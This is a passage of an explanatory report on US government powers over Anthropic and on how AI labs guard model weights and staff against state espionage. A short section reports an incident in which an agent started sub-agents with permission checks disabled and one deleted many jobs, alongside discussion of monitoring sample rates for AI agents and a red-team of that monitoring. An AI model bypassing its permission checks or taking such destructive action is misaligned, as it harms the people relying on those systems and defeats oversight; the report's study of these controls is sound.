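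Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model, and officials may have had secret information, such as about the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, it's unclear why the order covered only Anthropic. Without a published standard, a lab can't know how to comply, and its competitors can't tell whether their next models will be treated the same way. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model.

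The order was also legally uncertain. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* describes a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable. Legion argued that no existing export category covers a model that stays on its owner's servers, or the answers it gives. The objection is reasonable because a customer in Canada receives text, not the weights. But customers can use the answers to attack a computer or train another model, so the government has some reason to care about more than the weights.

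### Powers to direct a lab

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. How much the act would allow depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

| Demand | Legal position, according to Rozenshtein |
|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Well established, and common in defence purchasing |
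| Report on training and safety tests | President Biden used the Act for this, in an order since rescinded |
| Supply Claude without the contractual limits | Disputed, though the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards | Harder to justify, and raises unsettled free-speech questions |

The dispute over the contractual limits depends on whether they are part of the product. The government could say that it wants Claude with the same weights, only on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody Claude without them. By default, the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply.

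Retraining looks much more like making a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the government would have a better chance against Anthropic. A lab that received such an order would probably obey under protest and go straight to court, because disobeying is a crime.

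Presidents have hardly used the Act's broadest powers since the Korean War, so nobody can be sure how courts would interpret them. That uncertainty helps the government, because a company may give in to a credible threat before a court rules. Congress extended the Act through September 2026, and any later use depends on renewal.

### Powers to take one over

The Constitution allows the government to take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". The president can't do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

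Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that Anthropic's unusual structure might make it cheap to take over. The government could take control of an ordinary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each by paying $102 million for 51% of them. At Anthropic, even half the ordinary shares, worth about $650 billion at the end of the first day of trading, would not bring control. The trust and the founders' company hold control through special classes of stock, which might be cheap to take because they carry no share of the profits.

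The government might therefore take only the special shares. It would have to pay something for them, because control of Anthropic has value, but the compensation might be far below the company's full value. Ordinary shareholders could sue, but they bought into a public benefit corporation, whose directors are allowed to put its mission ahead of profit. OpenAI has a similar weakness, because a non-profit with 26% of its stock appoints the whole board.

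Porcaro thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, and says a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach. Employees are probably a bigger obstacle than judges. The government can seize shares and weights, but it can't own what researchers know, and many of them might resign. If they did, the government would control a model that competitors could overtake within months.

### What Anthropic told investors

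According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said in its prospectus that political backlash against its safety positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Foreign states can use visas to put pressure on researchers, and Washington can do the same to foreigners who work at American labs. Anthropic also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls among its open disputes. It said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

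According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus, but Porcaro thinks Anthropic may have left out the risk of seizure. Both could be right if the prospectus mentions nationalisation in general terms but not the cheaper route through the special shares.

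### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters choose who defends the country, and they didn't elect Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No army would want to do that during an attack. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raises some concerns about whether the Pentagon can depend on its supplier.

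However, a company that refuses to sell something has a veto only if nobody else sells it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers without such objections, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei had also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This argument would be much weaker if one lab were years ahead of the rest, because it could then deny the country a capability by refusing to sell. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. That would be better than leaving them to a contract negotiation, since neither Hegseth nor Amodei has a good claim to decide alone how much the state may watch its citizens.

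The labs' own warnings are another argument for state control, since a company that says its product could kill everyone can hardly expect officials to leave it alone. Porcaro writes that AI companies have spent years saying they cannot be trusted to wield this power alone, and asks what would happen if the government finally believed them. A lab that thinks it should be free of control has no good answer. But Amodei has asked for public rules that bind every developer, and a lab can consistently want those while objecting to an unexplained order against itself.

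State control also brings back the danger of concentrated power. The two uses Anthropic refused are among the easiest for a government to turn against its own people, and an official who took over the lab could remove the limits on both.

### Would other companies keep quiet?

A government that punishes one critic may silence others. Thirty-eight people who work in AI supported Anthropic, telling the California court that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology's risks. Groups with different politics, including the left-leaning Chamber of Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the company. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional,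 and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

So far the big labs have continued to warn publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI both published major warnings in June, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. But Anthropic could afford a fight that it thought might cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A start-up with one large government customer probably could not, and if it withheld warnings, outsiders would not know which ones.

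### Whether safety warnings caused the treatment

Lin found that Anthropic's public statements about the limits on military use were a substantial reason for the punishment. She did not find that officials punished the company for saying that AI could cause human extinction, and the history suggests they did not. Anthropic had been giving that warning for years while the Pentagon cleared it for classified work and signed contracts with it. The Pentagon also made a deal with OpenAI, whose leaders had given similar warnings.

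Anthropic's wider politics may still have contributed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its limits. He was angry and had an interest in that explanation, but David Sacks's attack on the company the previous October shows that some officials already resented its safety campaigning. Anthropic also alleged retaliation in the Washington case and lost, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The finding that speech caused the designation therefore comes from one trial judge's ruling.

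When Anthropic announced a dangerous capability, the government's first reaction was to want it. The company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before giving outsiders access in April. The National Security Agency and NASA soon began using the model, according to reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, while the government was arguing in court that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

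The June order is better evidence that a reputation for danger can lead a state to act against a lab. Officials acted on what Amazon's researchers had found, so Anthropic might have received the same order even if it had stayed silent. But it had said publicly for two months that models of this class were unusually good at cyberattacks, and officials who had heard that were probably readier to treat a disputed flaw as an emergency.

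## What labs have done to protect their models and staff

AI labs have hired former spies, moved sensitive research into closed rooms and limited how fast data can leave their computers. The Financial Times described many of these precautions in November 2026. On December 4 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still highly vulnerable to hackers working for states.

### Fewer ways to reach the weights

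The simplest precaution is to keep few copies of a model's weights and give few people access to them. Some labs were slow to do this. In the conference talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, where anyone who stole or infected the machine could get them. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people working out how American labs could reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale.

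In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the model weights. Anyone who still needed direct access would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. OpenAI described a similar system that year, an internal service called AccessManager that grants temporary permissions and can require several people to approve a sensitive request.

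A second approver protects the lab against one dishonest or coerced employee, and against a hacker who has taken over one person's account. Suppose 20 engineers can release the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a spy. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is under 2%. The benefit disappears if busy colleagues approve requests without checking them, because a thief can then easily get an honest person's approval.

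By August 2026, Anthropic had listed ten controls on its model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. They include two-person approval, a list of approved programs that makes it harder to run malware on the company's machines, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, so that a stolen session soon expires. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and didn't reveal which six they apply to, so readers can't tell whether the most important controls have exceptions.

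The 2024 plan also included decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so opening one sets off an alarm.

### Protected hardware

A lab can encrypt weights in storage, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, after proving to the lab that it is running approved software. An administrator at the data centre would see only encrypted data. In May 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips with this protection. Labs need it because they run their models largely in other companies' data centres, whose staff they don't hire or supervise.

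In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors that also undermined Nvidia's version. The attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, so a data centre with the best chips still needs guards and locked cabinets.

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, a breach that a government review board later called preventable. Microsoft has since moved such keys into hardware meant to prevent copying, and has tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

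### Slowing the file down

Limits on outgoing data slow down anyone who copies the weights over a network, including an insider. Anthropic included them in ASL-3, the security standard it adopted in May 2025. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes | Time if the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter |
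|---|---|---|
| One gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Ten megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

If the security team takes three days to notice the theft, a thief at the faster speed will have had the whole model for most of that time. At the slower speed, the thief will have about a sixth of it and probably won't be able to run it.

The last column matters because a thief could reduce the precision of the weights before copying them. Developers routinely do this to fit models onto smaller machines, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief could also send pieces through several connections at once, so a lab has to limit the total across all connections, not just each one.

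Serving customers also takes some of that capacity. Ten megabits per second carries roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A lab with hundreds of millions of users needs many times more, and a thief might hide pieces of the weights among the answers over time. OpenAI has stricter rules for its research systems. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had started blocking connections from them to the internet unless someone had approved them.

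### Closed rooms and delayed papers

Labs rely on compartmentalisation to protect ideas that a researcher could explain in conversation, which bandwidth limits can't protect. Constantin relays the Financial Times's November findings that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and different access rules for public and private meeting rooms. According to the July 2025 report, while OpenAI was developing the reasoning model o1 under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also "in the tent" before discussing it in shared areas.

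Meta goes further by barring employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building in Menlo Park. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on one person familiar with each company's plans, so these details are plausible but thinly sourced.

Google DeepMind has tightened control over what its researchers publish and where they work after leaving. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Business Insider reported the same month that some of its British staff had contracts that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year. These measures slow leaks to rivals, though a spy inside the company could ignore both. State law prevents labs in California from using such contracts.

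In its 2024 plan, Anthropic promised several levels of clearance for information such as training techniques, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of planting a recorder at OpenAI that allegedly worked for several days, which suggests that sweeps would have to be frequent.

### Vetting, monitoring and former spies

Labs also try to keep spies from joining, and to notice when a genuine employee starts working for a spy. Vetting is the best defence against applicants with false identities, because labs can check their stories through documents, former employers and interviews. It does much less against coercion, which can begin years after an honest person joins.

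*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites hiring figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data. Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

The figures show that labs now take espionage more seriously, but the spending is still small. If all 33 of Anthropic's new recruits earned $500,000, their salaries would total $16.5 million. At its third-quarter rate, the company earns that much revenue in a little over two hours. Salaries for one specialism are only part of a security budget, and some of the increase reflects the company's overall growth.

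The more prominent recruits are advisers and executives. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and in August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, to run corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. They know how intelligence services operate and whom to call in Washington, but they don't do the technical work of securing the labs' systems.

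Former intelligence officers can also teach executives to recognize an approach by a foreign spy. Eric O'Neill, who worked in counter-intelligence for the FBI, told Fortune that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, with a relationship that moves unusually fast. It seldom begins with a request for secrets. He wants companies to give other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen. That seems sensible given the allegations about Nvidia's Jensen Huang, since a junior security officer can hardly overrule a chief executive.

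Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to the Financial Times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its safety framework, sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log every critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or the AI systems themselves.

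ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checked a quarter of the important actions taken by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which AI used software tools. If a misbehaving agent took ten harmful actions and the monitor detected every harmful action it checked, checking a quarter of actions at random would give a 94% chance of catching at least one, compared with 2% at the lower rate. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all happened in the traffic it checked at the lower rate.

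In another case, Anthropic wasn't logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this. A human spy using the same gap in logging would have avoided deleting anything, and so might have gone unnoticed.

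### Helping an employee under threat

Labs have published much more about catching disloyal employees than about helping threatened ones. Anthropic's 2024 plan mentions a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. This could help threatened staff, but reporting alone is not enough for a researcher whose parents are in danger.

A lab's support can change whether a threatened researcher helps a state. Suppose again that the researcher loses 10 by refusing and 3 by helping. If the lab's lawyers, money and government contacts could cut the expected loss for refusing from 10 to 2, the researcher would do better to refuse.

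A lab could promise employees that they won't lose their jobs or visa sponsorship for reporting an approach by a foreign agent, and name someone outside their chain of command who will hear the report in confidence. It could also pay for an immigration lawyer or help relatives move. A lab can't free an employee's brother from a foreign prison, but it can remove the employee's fear of the lab itself, which a foreign handler would otherwise exploit.

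### What the safety frameworks promise

The labs make their public security promises in their safety frameworks. Microsoft has a Frontier Governance Framework, and SpaceXAI published a Risk Management Framework when it was still called xAI. Companies revise these documents often, so the table includes dates.

| Framework | Main security promise | Protection against states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry above certain thresholds |
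| OpenAI, April 2025 | Layered controls for models of "High" capability, and no further development of "Critical" ones until it has a suitable standard | Names no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 for dangerous weapons and cyber abilities, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Recommends SL4 once a model can automate AI research |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Restrict the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams | Names no RAND level |
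| Meta, February 2025 | Limit models of critical risk to a few experts, with whatever protection is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Names no RAND level |
| xAI, August 2025 | Stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state | None promised |

Google DeepMind most clearly links how well it should guard a model to what the model can do, but the security levels it sets are low. SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, which seems like little protection for a model that could help build a biological weapon. Meta's qualification about commercial practicality could excuse almost any shortcoming, while xAI at least said clearly which attackers it was not trying to stop.

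None of these companies unconditionally promises to keep out a leading state today. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both argue that one lab's security does limited good if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. This argument is sound when several companies have similar models, but weak for a lab with a clear lead, because thieves could not steal an equivalent model from its competitors.

### ASL-3 and the insiders it left out

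Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not the most capable state attackers. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed the standard's wording on insiders. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

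Anthropic counted anyone as "sophisticated," regardless of skill, if they had access to systems that process the weights or could ask for temporary access. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to steal the model.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, accused it of quietly weakening the standard just before it had to meet it. Other critics worried about people outside the company, such as employees of the cloud providers that host the model, and thought that hundreds of people might have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't yet stop a well-placed insider, and it was better to admit this than to claim otherwise. But the company rewrote the standard a week before applying it, so the standard was not much of a constraint.

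The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every lab should do. Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 or better and to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched those projects by April 2026. Its recommendations for the industry are far stricter. Once AI can automate AI research, labs should have security at about SL4, and even malicious employees should get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to the company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive.

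Anthropic has agreed to follow these recommendations only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, welcomed the wording on chief executives and took the new policy to mean that security must now cover insiders. But according to the August risk report, the company's protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or advanced state attacks.

In one surprising exception, the recommendations wouldn't require labs to guard their weights against companies or states that had accepted a credible industry-wide safety regime. If China joined such a regime and kept to it, an American lab could treat Chinese spying as a commercial problem rather than a potential cause of catastrophe, though few people in Washington would see it that way.

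### How secure the labs are now

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Estimates were no better eighteen months later. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said neither was "even fully" at that level.

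Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an outsider could easily misjudge whether a company is just above or below SL3. But Anthropic had already said in August that no frontier developer's security, including its own, was good enough to stop advanced state attacks. Nobody in this dispute has claimed that either lab is at SL4.

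Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect, according to ai.rud.is. It will probably have more places to defend as it rents computing power from providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers to improve faster than its defences. It also predicts that rivals will be more tempted to steal model weights as it gets better at preventing distillation, which is copying a model through its answers.

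### The obstacles to SL5

RAND judged in a 2024 report that labs couldn't yet reach SL5 and would need help from the national security agencies. Thiergart agrees that it would be difficult, because every program, cable and supplier gives an attacker another possible way in. SL5 would therefore require a radically simpler system for training and running models. Labs might have to disconnect this system from all other networks, and she left open whether they could still serve customers from it.

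The supply chain is also hard to secure. To trust every component, a lab would need to know who made its chips, network switches and cooling controllers, many of which come from abroad. Moving all of that manufacturing to the United States would take longer than Thiergart thinks the labs have. Putting engineers next to remote data centres in the desert would make both easier to guard, but the engineers don't want to live there.

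Thiergart's task force wanted labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, and she thought the work had begun about three years late. Even if labs couldn't stop every attack, they could make attacks much more expensive. Under RAND's definitions, if a lab moved from SL3 to SL4, an attacker would need about ten times as many people and a hundred times the budget, so fewer states would be able or willing to try.

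### Slower research and fewer witnesses

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants labs to isolate their systems, control their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, but admits that this could slow development. Thiergart thinks labs would lose too much productivity if they adopted the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes.

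How much a lab should let security slow its research depends on what it would lose in a theft. Suppose a lab is 26 weeks ahead of a foreign rival and a complete theft would erase that lead. Security that slows research by 10% delays the lab by about five weeks a year. If the lab cares only about its lead, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If the security slows research by only 2%, the threshold falls to four points. Two-person approval probably meets that threshold easily, but separate buildings for every team might not. A lab that also fears what a thief would do with the model should accept more delay.

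Some delay may be useful. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company would use the six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei, its chief executive, said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had recently been releasing models every four to six weeks, so the delay amounts to about one release. The company survived its earlier interruptions, and Amodei has been asking for a slower pace.

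Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong. An engineer who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. One who does may hesitate to report it on a network where the company logs everything. Anthropic offers staff an anonymous way to report violations of its safety commitments, but employees will trust its anonymity only if they believe the company isn't monitoring it.

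Outsiders can improve a lab's security if the lab gives them access. In February and March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The company described the remaining gaps only in its unredacted report, to keep them out of search results and AI training data. Giving selected evaluators the full version is better than telling nobody, because it lets experts check the work without publishing details that thieves could use.

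### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

In *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, published on the conservative site HotAir six days after the FBI arrested Alfozan, Sexton (2026) used one engineer's case to raise the question of spying by foreign staff in general. American labs could not function without foreign staff. Thiergart said that non-citizens make up an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff, and that some hold positions no one else could fill. She also guessed that 70% of xAI's technical staff were East Asian, but that is an informal impression of ethnicity, and many of them may be American citizens.

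The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how such suspicion can go wrong. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but later also prosecuted academics over undisclosed links to China. MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of those charged.

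One of the academics was Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee. His university fired him, a jury failed to reach a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he found no racial bias in its decisions but that grouping the cases under that name helped create a harmful perception of it.

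The initiative may also have driven away people the country wanted to keep. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. A group that campaigns for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. But a lab could fall behind after losing a much smaller share of its Chinese-born researchers, and some of those who leave would go to work for its competitors in China.

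One of the department's successes in those years came from investigating people's conduct. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, used a false name to cultivate an engineer at GE Aviation. The engineer, who was born in China, cooperated with the FBI. Agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. If GE had treated every Chinese-born engineer as a suspect, this one might have been much less willing to help.

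A lab can apply the same principle by screening for access and conduct. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 were born abroad and 200 can access the model weights. If the lab screened by birthplace, it would watch 1,500 people, most of whom can't access the weights, and ignore the US-born employees who can. It could instead watch the 200 people with access, whatever their passports, for conduct such as unexplained copying, hidden payments or undisclosed meetings with foreign officials.

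Nationality has some relevance, because a state can more easily threaten people whose families live within its reach. A lab can deal with this by asking everyone with sensitive access the same confidential questions about foreign contacts and pressure, and offering them all the same help. An American with a husband in Moscow might need that help more than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California.

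The law also pushes labs in this direction. American employers generally can't reject applicants because of their national origin, and many can't legally require citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had discriminated against non-citizens while trying to comply with export rules. Export controls do sometimes depend on nationality, as Anthropic found in June, and a lab then has to restrict access to the technology they cover.

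### Government help and government duties

A company can't match a foreign intelligence service with its own money and staff, so most proposals involve the American government. Rosen wants officials to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs. Thiergart suggests that intelligence agencies test the labs' defences by attacking them. She also thinks the government needs a new way to vet lab staff, because security clearances take too long for the AI industry and labs can't replace their foreign employees with citizens.

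DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives call the help one-sided. This may be partly unavoidable because agencies have to protect their sources, but it is still a bad arrangement if companies hand over information and learn nothing that would help them recognise the next spy.

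Help may not be enough if labs skimp on security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, including against insiders, but sets no minimum level of security. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to state which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state attackers. Neither requires labs to reach SL4.

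Thiergart prefers rewards for data centres that reach a given security level, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, which would appeal to companies that are short of power. A mandatory standard would be fairer among competitors, because careful labs wouldn't lose time to careless ones, but it makes no sense to require SL5 before engineers know how to build it. It would be more realistic to require SL3 now and SL4 by a set date, with inspectors who can test the result.

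Labs have reason to be wary of American government inspectors. An agency that tests a lab's defences learns where the model weights are stored and who can release them, and in 2026 the government threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model without restrictions. A law could reduce this risk by requiring independent inspectors and barring the government from using what they learn for anything except security.
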